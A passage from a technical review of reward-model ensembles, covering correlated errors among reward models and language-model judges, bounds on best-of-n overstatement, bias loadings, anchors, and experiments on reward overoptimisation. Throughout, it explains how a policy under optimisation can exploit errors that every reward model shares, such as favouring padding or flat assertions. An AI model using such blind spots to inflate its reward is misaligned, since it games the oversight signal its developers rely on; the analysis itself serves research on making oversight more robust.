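Here q is true quality, b_k(x) is reward model k's offset on the prompt, and e_k is an error that varies with the response. The scores must first be put on a common scale. The offset absorbs the average error over the responses the policy might write, so e_k averages zero on each prompt. The offset serves as the free constant C_k(x) and cannot change which response scores highest. A tendency to overrate long responses can change this, so it belongs in e_k even if every reward model has it.

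Suppose J reward models have errors of variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has J variance terms and J(J − 1) covariance terms, so the variance of the mean error ē is

Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With m independent errors the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reward models:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

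For J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ² and the effective number of members is 5/3.4 ≈ 1.47. Doubling the ensemble to ten raises the effective number only to 1.56, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ ≈ 1.67 however large the ensemble is.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) apply the same equal-correlation model to teams of AI agents and find the same floor. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language-model judges is worth 2.18 independent ones.

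Correlation between errors also changes the Bayesian estimate of quality. In the earlier example of two reward models that scored a response 3 and 2 points above average, the posterior mean was 1.67 with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it drops to 2.5/1.75, or 1.43, because the second score adds less information. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, derived a Bayesian combination for dependent, normally distributed errors and found the result quite sensitive to the dependence.

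A single ρ describes how pairs of models err together, so it does not determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions. In one case, four outcomes are equally likely: all three fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or only the third fails. In another, the four equally likely outcomes are that none fails or that one of the three possible pairs fails. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, yet all three models fail together a quarter of the time in the first and never in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and reports that 67 language models all missed 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, where a model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The effective number therefore describes variance, and it can understate the risk from rare responses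 that every member misjudges.

### How much best-of-n sampling can exploit

Variance alone does not say how badly selection goes wrong. Let z_i be the ensemble's mean error on the i-th of n responses, with variance v, and assume that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so that E[exp(t·z_i)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every t. Then for any t > 0

E[max z_i] ≤ (1/t) · log Σ E[exp(t·z_i)] ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2

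The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

The error on the response that best-of-n selects cannot exceed the largest error in the sample, so the bound applies to that response too, apart from the harmless offset. By a similar argument, the selected response is worse than the best one in the sample by at most twice the bound on average.

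The last column below gives the expected overstatement when errors are normal and quality is also normal with variance σ².

| Ensemble, n = 32 | v | Bound | Expected value, normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | σ² | 2.63σ | 1.46σ |
| Five, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68σ² | 2.17σ | 1.09σ |
| Five, independent | 0.20σ² | 1.18σ | 0.38σ |

Five correlated models cut the bound by 18%, compared with 55% if they were independent. The bound is loose, as the last column shows. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, with 50,000 prompts per setting, overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

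The derivation allows the n responses to depend on one another, but it requires their errors to stay centred on zero with light tails, even after the search has adapted to earlier scores. Policy training violates this requirement whenever it moves towards responses that the ensemble overrates, so the bound describes best-of-n from a fixed policy far better than it describes reinforcement learning.

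### A common error passes through any weights

Now let every reward model's error contain the same term: e_k = c + u_k, where c(x, y) depends on the response but not on the model. The error of the weighted score is

Σ w_k(x) · (c + u_k) = c · Σ w_k(x) + Σ w_k(x) · u_k = c + Σ w_k(x) · u_k

Because the weights sum to one on every prompt, the weighted average contains the shared error c in full. This holds whether the weights are constant or depend on the prompt, and whether they come from a posterior, stacking, a gate or a router.

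Conservative rules don't correct a shared error either. Adding c to every score raises the minimum and the median by c. The spread of the scores stays the same, so the mean minus a variance penalty also rises by c.

In the equal-correlation example, the mean has variance 0.68σ², of which the common term contributes ρσ² = 0.6σ². Weights could affect only the remaining 0.08σ². Eliminating it entirely would lower the bound at n = 32 from 2.17σ to 2.04σ.

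Some real biases come close to this case. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs containing the same wrong answer in two versions, one stated flatly and one prefaced with an admission of doubt. All five models significantly preferred the flat version. If all five prefer it on a given pair, no non-negative weighting of their scores can reverse the order.

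### Biases that affect some members more than others

The result changes if the same bias has a different strength in each reward model:

e_k = λ_k(x) · c + u_k

The number λ_k(x) is model k's loading on the bias. The weighted score now contains c · Σ w_k(x)λ_k(x), and the weights can shrink this term by favouring models with small loadings. With non-negative weights, the combined loading lies between the smallest and largest λ_k, so the bias disappears only if some model has zero loading or two models have loadings of opposite sign.

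Take a bias towards length that affects two of three models, with loadings 1, 1 and 0, and let c and the three u_k be independent with variance 1. The error variance of the weighted score is

(w₁ + w₂)² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃²

Equal weights give a variance of 0.78. Using only the third model removes the length bias but gives a variance of 1, because there are no other models to average out its error. The best weights, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, give a variance of 0.60.

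The argument so far doesn't require weights that depend on the prompt. If the same two models had the bias on every prompt, constant weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would work just as well. The table below gives the average error variance in two situations where the loadings depend on the prompt.

| Where the bias acts | Equal weights | Best fixed weights | Best weights per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
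| Models 1 and 2, on half the prompts; no bias on the rest | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Models 1 and 2 on half the prompts, models 2 and 3 on the other half | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The first row could describe a mix of open-ended questions and questions with one-word answers, which leave no room for padding. Most of the improvement there comes from better constant weights. Varying the weights by prompt helps more in the second row, where a different reward model is reliable for each kind of prompt.

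Reward models can err in opposite directions on length. Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one on school mathematics problems, both when the correct answer was short (171 words on average) and when it was padded to 477 words. An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it, apparently because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. Loadings of opposite sign can cancel. For example, if two models have loadings of 1 and −0.5, weights of one third and two thirds bring the combined loading to zero.

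The base language model is another source of unequal loadings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text from their own base model. An ensemble whose members share a base model with the policy could therefore collectively overrate the policy's style, and that loading depends more on the policy than on the prompt.

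### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A natural hope is that the ensemble gives some warning, with members disagreeing about the responses they overrate. Measure disagreement by the variance of the scores around their mean, D = (1/J) Σ (r_k − R)², where R is the mean score. Anything common to all members cancels in r_k − R. If the members also have the same offset, the expected value is

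E[D] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Unequal offsets increase D but don't affect which response wins. Without them, E[D] and the variance of the mean error sum to σ². For five models with ρ = 0, E[D] is 0.80σ² and the variance of the mean error is 0.20σ². With ρ = 0.9, they are 0.08σ² and 0.92σ². So among ensembles whose models have the same individual accuracy, those that agree most have the least reliable average.

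Cleverer statistics cannot get round this. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, and define

q′ = q + h and e′_k = e_k − h for every k

Then q′ + b_k + e′_k = q + b_k + e_k, so every score is unchanged. Quality and the common error have both changed, but no calculation based on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

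Suppose all the reward models score one response 5 and another 3. These scores may be correct, or the true qualities may be 3 and 5, with every model overrating the first response by 2 and underrating the second by 2. Both explanations give the observed scores the same probability, so Bayesian inference leaves the odds between them at their prior value, however many responses the models score.

The same ambiguity undermines the one case in which weights could help. Return to the three reward models, two of which give higher scores to longer responses. Perhaps those two are biased. Or perhaps the extra length carries useful detail, and the third model fails to notice it. In the second case true quality includes c, the first two models have errors u₁ and u₂, and the third has the error u₃ − c. The scores are identical, but the best weights are not:

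| Weights | Error variance if length is a bias | Error variance if length is real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In either case, a developer who guesses wrongly does worse than with equal weights. Choosing between the rows requires outside evidence or an assumption.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route. Its method analyses the covariance of scores from a panel of language-model judges, separates direct links between particular judges from hidden factors that influence many, and treats the strongest hidden factor as quality. This had a lower average error than the plain mean on all six datasets of numerical ratings. The headline improvement of 26.8% is over majority voting, and the improvement over the mean on the same dataset is about 9%. Results on preference data were mixed.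 On the SHP dataset, this version of the method was right 54.3% of the time, against 63.4% for the mean.

The assumption is reasonable for ordinary text, where good and bad responses differ a lot, but it becomes riskier under optimisation. If a policy learns to produce responses of similar quality with very different amounts of padding, padding could be the strongest factor in the scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption is in doubt.

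### Anchors

An anchor is evidence about quality from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer or fresh human labels. With a perfect anchor a developer could subtract q from each score and see the errors directly. Most anchors are noisy. Suppose one gives q + η, where η has variance τ² and is independent of the reward models' errors. Subtracting it from the scores leaves e_k − η (plus the offset), and the term −η now appears in every model's apparent error. The measured covariance between models j and k is

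Cov(e_j − η, e_k − η) = Cov(e_j, e_k) + τ²

Anchor error of variance τ² looks the same as an error of that variance shared by all the reward models. With four reward models, each with error variance σ² = 1 and pairwise error correlation ρ = 0.5, the true variance of the mean error is 0.625. An anchor with τ² = 1 raises the apparent variance to 1.625 and the apparent correlation from 0.5 to 0.75.

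A second anchor solves the problem if its noise is independent of the first one's. The developer measures one set of errors against the first anchor and another set against the second, and takes the covariance between the two sets:

Cov(e_j − η₁, e_k − η₂) = Cov(e_j, e_k)

In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with the values above, a single anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two anchors gave 0.623.

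An anchor that shares the ensemble's mistakes errs in the other direction, by hiding the common error. If η equals c, then e_k − η is just u_k. A model related to those in the ensemble is therefore a poor choice of anchor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

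Finding two suitable anchors is hard outside tasks with checkable answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality on the latter. Measuring the shared error with a guarantee also takes a lot of data. With 80 prompts that had exact answers, the typical estimate of the ensemble's error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. Reducing that allowance to about the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

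Choosing weights is easier than measuring risk, because independent anchor noise adds τ² to every entry of the covariance matrix. This raises the error variance of every weighted average by τ², so the ranking of possible weights stays the same. One noisy anchor can therefore be enough to find good weights, given enough data, even though it exaggerates the shared error. Reducing an error that all the members share equally requires adding the anchor's evidence to the reward itself, for instance as a term for passing an exact check or as new training labels for the reward models.

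### Near-duplicates and the posterior

Once the covariance matrix Σ of the errors is known, the weights that minimise the error variance wᵀΣw, subject to summing to one, are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones. Consider three reward models whose errors all have variance 1. The first two are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. Equal weights give a variance of (3 + 2 × 0.9)/9 = 0.533. The best weights are about 0.256, 0.256 and 0.487, and the variance falls to 0.487. In effective numbers, the three models are worth 1.88 independent ones under equal weights and 2.05 under the best weights.

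The gain is modest, about 4% off the best-of-n bound, and it requires a good estimate of Σ. If a model is both noisier than another and highly correlated with it, the formula can give it a negative weight, so developers who want non-negative weights have to add that constraint. In Afrin and Shihab's own small test, covariance-based weighting did not yield reliably better responses than the plain mean.

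Posterior weights do not achieve this gain because Bayesian model averaging scores each reward model separately, without using the covariance of their errors. If the three models fit the comparisons equally well and have equal priors, each gets a third of the weight. The two near-duplicates then get two thirds between them, although their best combined share is 0.51. More data does not correct this, because the posterior concentrates on whichever model happens to be ahead and the error variance rises towards 1, the value for a single model. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which adding an exact copy of a model doubles that model's weight in Bayesian model averaging but leaves the stacking prediction unchanged.

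George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, attributes the problem to the prior. Giving every model equal probability gives a group of similar models more total probability than an isolated one. George's example is a regression with one distinctive predictor and several near-copies of another. With ten predictors there are 1,024 possible subsets, so an equal prior gives the model containing only the distinctive predictor a probability of 1/1,024. The subsets are effectively four different models, and a prior that treated those four equally would give it 1/4. A dilution prior spreads probability evenly over neighbourhoods of similar models and divides each neighbourhood's share among its members.

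One simple version makes a model's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each. If the third model then moves to coincide with the second, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With one minus the error correlation as the distance, this rule gives the three reward models probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. The resulting variance is 0.487, which matches the optimum to three decimal places.

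The dilution prior matters only when data are scarce, because more data soon outweigh it. Here it changes the odds between the independent model and a near-duplicate by a factor of 1.8, which is negligible beside the factor of 485 million that 1,000 comparisons produced in the earlier example. George adds that such priors are unsuitable for comparing two models directly, since the evidence for one over the other should not depend on which other models are on the list. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an economic application in which a dilution prior predicted about as well as a uniform one but led to very different conclusions about which variables mattered.

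Dilution is also difficult to apply to reward models because two models can give similar scores when they share an error or when they are both right, and the scores alone do not show which. A distance based on raw scores would therefore penalise two accurate models for agreeing. Stacking avoids this problem by comparing the combined prediction with labels, so it depends heavily on the quality of those labels.

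### How shared training data corrupts the weights

Reusing the reward models' training data to set their weights can strongly favour a worse model. Suppose model A has partly memorised that data. It gives the annotators' choices a typical probability of 0.95 there and 0.65 on new comparisons, while model B gives 0.80 and 0.72. B's log-likelihood is higher by 0.10 nats per comparison on new data, but A's is higher by 0.17 nats on the training pairs. After 1,000 training pairs, the posterior odds favour A by a factor of e^172. Stacking on the same pairs would also put all its weight on A. If A memorised some topics more thoroughly than others, weights that vary by prompt would favour it most on the topics where its fit to the training data is the poorest guide to its accuracy on new comparisons.

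Using held-out comparisons removes the memorisation, but the comparisons still reflect annotators' habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a preference dataset used to train four reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since lists are sometimes clearer. But on controlled pairs that differed mainly in jargon or mainly in vagueness, the reward models favoured these features much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

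Suppose the whole 65.5% is bias. Take held-out pairs that are equal in quality, where one response has a list. A reward model without the bias gives each response a probability of 0.5 and has an average log score of −0.693. A reward model that copies the bias exactly gives the response with the list a probability of 0.655 and has an average log score of −0.644. Over 1,000 such pairs, the difference of 0.049 nats per pair produces odds of more than 10²¹ to one in favour of the biased model. The held-out test has worked as designed, since the biased model does predict the annotators better.

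In the error model, biased labels are an anchor whose error η is the same c that affects some of the reward models. Measured against that anchor, the biased models appear to be free of c, and the unbiased one appears to have an error of −c. In the example with length, a developer who trusted such labels would choose weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the true error variance would be 1.00 instead of the 0.78 from equal weights. If the weights vary by prompt, the biased models gain the most weight on prompts where responses differ most in length or format, which are also the prompts where a policy has most to gain from exploiting the bias.

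Developers can use edited pairs to measure loadings without relying on annotators' taste. Fein and colleagues knew which mathematics answers were correct and changed only the wording, so if padding changed how often a reward model chose the correct answer, that was direct evidence of bias. A developer could estimate λ_k(x) for each kind of prompt this way and set the weights accordingly. The method covers only the biases that someone has thought to test, but a policy under strong optimisation can find others.

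## Measurements: how far models' errors coincide

Measuring how strongly models' errors correlate requires knowing the right answers. Most researchers have therefore used exam questions and general language models, some of which judged other models' answers. The results partly carry over to reward models, because a reward model is usually a language model with further training.

### Agreement on wrong answers

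*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and used a regression to relate this rate to the models' characteristics.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
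| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random errors | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, two accurate models from different companies make more similar mistakes than two average models from the same company. A developer who builds an ensemble from several companies' best reward models may therefore get less diversity than expected.

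In a third dataset, which is closer to reward modelling, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated each model's difference from their rating as its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from noise in the human ratings, since every model's error on a pair is measured against the same rating.

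Accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on ten-option questions would agree on 81.1% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives κ = 0.47. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity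 rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). If reward models behave the same way, an ensemble of reward models closely related to the policy would overrate the policy's typical mistakes from the start of training.

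*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* includes a test of nine judges on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.44, which makes the panel equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, below the best single judge's 95.5%. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people, the judges were unanimous 319 times and wrong in 9.1% of those cases. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

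Using different companies' models helped little. The mean error correlation on the sentence questions was 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Weighting the judges by accuracy, using the correct labels to fit the weights, raised the panel's score on these questions only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on the error correlations brought the panel to about 94% on RewardBench, still below the best judge, and did worse than a majority vote on another dataset. All these weights were the same for every input, so weights that vary by input might still help.

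### The ceiling on choosing a model for each input

A method that outputs one of several models' answers cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen shows that the accuracy of any such method, including any kind of router or vote, is therefore at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong.

It also covers prompt-conditioned weights when there are only two responses to compare, since no weights can reverse a unanimous preference. With three or more responses, averaging can select one that is no reward model's first choice, which a router cannot do. For example, if one model scores three responses 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them 0, 9 and 10, equal weights select the second response. An average can therefore be right when every model's first choice is wrong, but it cannot select a response if all the models score the same alternative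 higher.

The first three rows below are Chen's results. The last is from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that legal experts checked.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
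| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Colombian law, multiple choice | 15 | 305 | 90.5% | 98.4% |

The last column overstates the models' ability, especially on multiple-choice tests. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, slightly more than the 98.4% in the legal test. Chen found that at least one model was right on each of 79 science questions when the models were given options, but that every model was wrong on 10 of them without options. The problem is worse for reward models that compare two responses, since at least one of five choosing at random would be right 97% of the time.

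A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3% on the legal test, far below the ceiling and lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

Gemini was wrong on 29 of the 305 questions, and at least one other model was right on 24 of those. To correct all 24 errors, a weighting would have to identify these questions, shift the weight to a model that answers them correctly, and keep it on Gemini for the 276 it gets right. Suppose the weighting overrides Gemini on half of the 24 and, by mistake, on 5% of the 276. If the replacement answers are right on half of the overridden questions in the first group and 80% of those in the second, the weighting gains six correct answers and loses about three, a net improvement of about one percentage point.

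Manrique and colleagues found that the models ranked in much the same order across all ten areas of law, so weights fitted by area would favour Gemini almost everywhere. A useful weighting would need more specific information than the area, such as which models are accurate on a particular statute.

Chen tested whether a question's wording shows which model to use, with four routers and a pool of 15 models. On 480 questions from four benchmarks, a perfect choice of model for each question would have added 4.4 points to the best model's accuracy of 92.3%. A classifier that used each question's words and subject captured 9% of that gain on held-out questions, with a confidence interval from −67% to 50%. Two stronger classifiers did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, picked the best overall model every time. The test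 is small, and reward models may specialise more than general-purpose models do. Still, the gap between the best model and a perfect choice is poor evidence that a gate could close it.

### Numerical errors that averaging leaves behind

Multiple-choice answers can only outvote one another, whereas reward scores are numbers whose errors can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested averaging on questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. The error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. For each model they split it into three parts:

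error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c is its additional average error on the question, and u varies from one answer to the next. Averaging several answers from one model reduces only u. In the median model, c made up 90.6% of the error variance, and averaging 30 answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%.

Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but their average errors per question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after this trend was removed. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers. No combination significantly beat the most accurate model. Shared training text or features of the questions could explain the correlation. Errors in the answer key explain little of it, since removing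 suspect items barely changed the results.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let groups of copies of one model see each other's estimates and revise their own. By the third round, the spread within groups had fallen by 93%, but the error shared by a model's answers had hardly changed. A conservative rule that penalised disagreement would have rated the later estimates much safer, although they were about as wrong as before.

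### Looking for shared errors in contradictions and activations

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried to detect errors that two models have in common. They tested pairs of 15 models on true and false claims from five datasets. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

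p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 20% and ρ = 0.3, this is 8.8%, of which 4.0 points would occur even with independent errors.

One of Gorbett and colleagues' checks works without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels those answers look the same as correct ones. The researchers prove that no higher minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

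Applying this to reward models takes some care, because a reward model that compares a true response with a false one prefers one of them and so cannot contradict itself on that pair. A developer could instead use two opposite questions as separate prompts and check whether the reward model scores "yes" above "no" on both.

The researchers also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Using the probes' predictions instead of the models' answers reduced the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). Pairing models from different families lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and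 with a second type of probe it rose slightly.

Another classifier used the activations to find shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. Its better version ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time on data like its training data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets, where chance is 50%. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot reveal a common error, because the probes and the classifier learned from labelled claims, and the labels provide information that the scores lack. The drop on new datasets suggests that such a detector may also do worse during policy training, which keeps changing the text it must assess. All the claims came from fixed datasets, and the researchers did not test text generated by a model under supervision.

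### Ranking responses to the same prompt

Best-of-n and policy training depend on how responses to the same prompt compare, and a judge's overall agreement with a reference can be a misleading measure of how well it compares them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but this fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest captured 21.0% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

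The two correlations differ because most of the variance lay between prompts, 74% of it for the judge and 81% for the reference. Both gave low scores to all the responses on some prompts and high scores on others. Agreement within prompts contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which, like the free constant C(x), cannot affect which response wins.

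Ties also made the judge less effective, because it used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs. Reward models produce finer scores, so the 21.0% may be too low for them. But in a second test on 500 prompts, the correlation was lower within prompts than overall for all five judges. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69.4% of the possible improvement.

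If a developer weighted reward models by their overall correlation with quality, a model could get a large weight just by recognising difficult prompts. Fitting the weights to comparisons between responses to the same prompt avoids this.

The correlation between judges' scores can overstate how much error they share, because scores also correlate when judges correctly recognise quality. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the scores of 13 language-model judges had a mean correlation of 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on one with labels from GPT-4. The paper converts these figures into about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. The same calculation would count any number of perfect judges as one, since their scores would have a correlation of 1.

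Studies of fixed responses can identify reward models that make the same mistakes on ordinary text and so add little to an ensemble. They are less informative about the errors that remain after optimisation, because selection changes the proportion of shared to independent error. In the earlier example of five reward models with an error correlation of 0.6, shared error accounts for 60% of each model's error variance but about 88% of the variance of their average error. If the errors are normally distributed, it also accounts for about 88% of the expected overstatement in the response that best-of-n selects. Policy training can also increase the total overstatement by moving towards kinds of response that all the reward models overrate and that no fixed test set contains. Measuring this effect requires optimising against an ensemble and checking the highest-scoring responses against an independent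 standard.

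## Controlled experiments: fixed ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Prompt-conditioned weights need to outperform a fixed ensemble with a penalty for disagreement, which is a stronger baseline than a plain average. Most of the evidence on such ensembles dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from reward models that are tiny by current standards. Experiments from 2026 are less favourable to them.

### Five reward models and a synthetic standard

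Coste and colleagues, whose study made ensembles popular as a defence against overoptimisation, used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a reference reward model with 7 billion. The reference model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In the noisy version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

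In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, the reference reward did not fall when responses were chosen using the ensemble's minimum or the variance penalty. When they were chosen using the mean, it fell if the labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final reference reward was about 30% higher than the average single model's without label noise, and about 75% higher with it. These percentages depend on where zero lies on the reference model's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the reference model scored the ensemble's responses higher than those of a single reward model when the labels were noisy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

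| Size of each reward model | Best-of-12,500, mean | Best-of-12,500, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n at 44 million parameters, all three rules won about 58% of comparisons, and most of the gain came from using five models, regardless of the rule that combined them. The penalty mattered more in PPO, where the policy can move towards whatever one member overrates. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1.

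The conservative rules alone did not stop overoptimisation in PPO, but adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 did. The reference reward then stayed near its best level when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required β = 0.2, and the final reference reward was clearly lower.

According to the appendix, the five ensemble members had slightly different losses on held-out comparisons, but these differences did not predict which members best-of-n would exploit. The member with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Bayesian model averaging and stacking both favour low held-out loss, so in this case they could have moved weight towards the members that were easier to exploit. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the example shows that a reward model with lower held-out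 loss can be easier to exploit, even without label noise.

### Human preferences and habits that every member learns

Eisenstein and colleagues replaced the synthetic labels with real annotators' choices on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For a third task, they trained models to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. To vary the ensemble members more thoroughly, they pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built ensembles of five models whose members differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed.

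The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Two models picked the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

The scores of the selected summaries give a rough estimate of how much error a shared pretraining run causes. In best-of-64, a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave its own selections an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. With the last score as the baseline, the selecting model scored its selections 0.53 too high, and models from the same run scored them 0.28 too high, or 53% as much. For the two smaller model sizes, the share was 71% to 73%.

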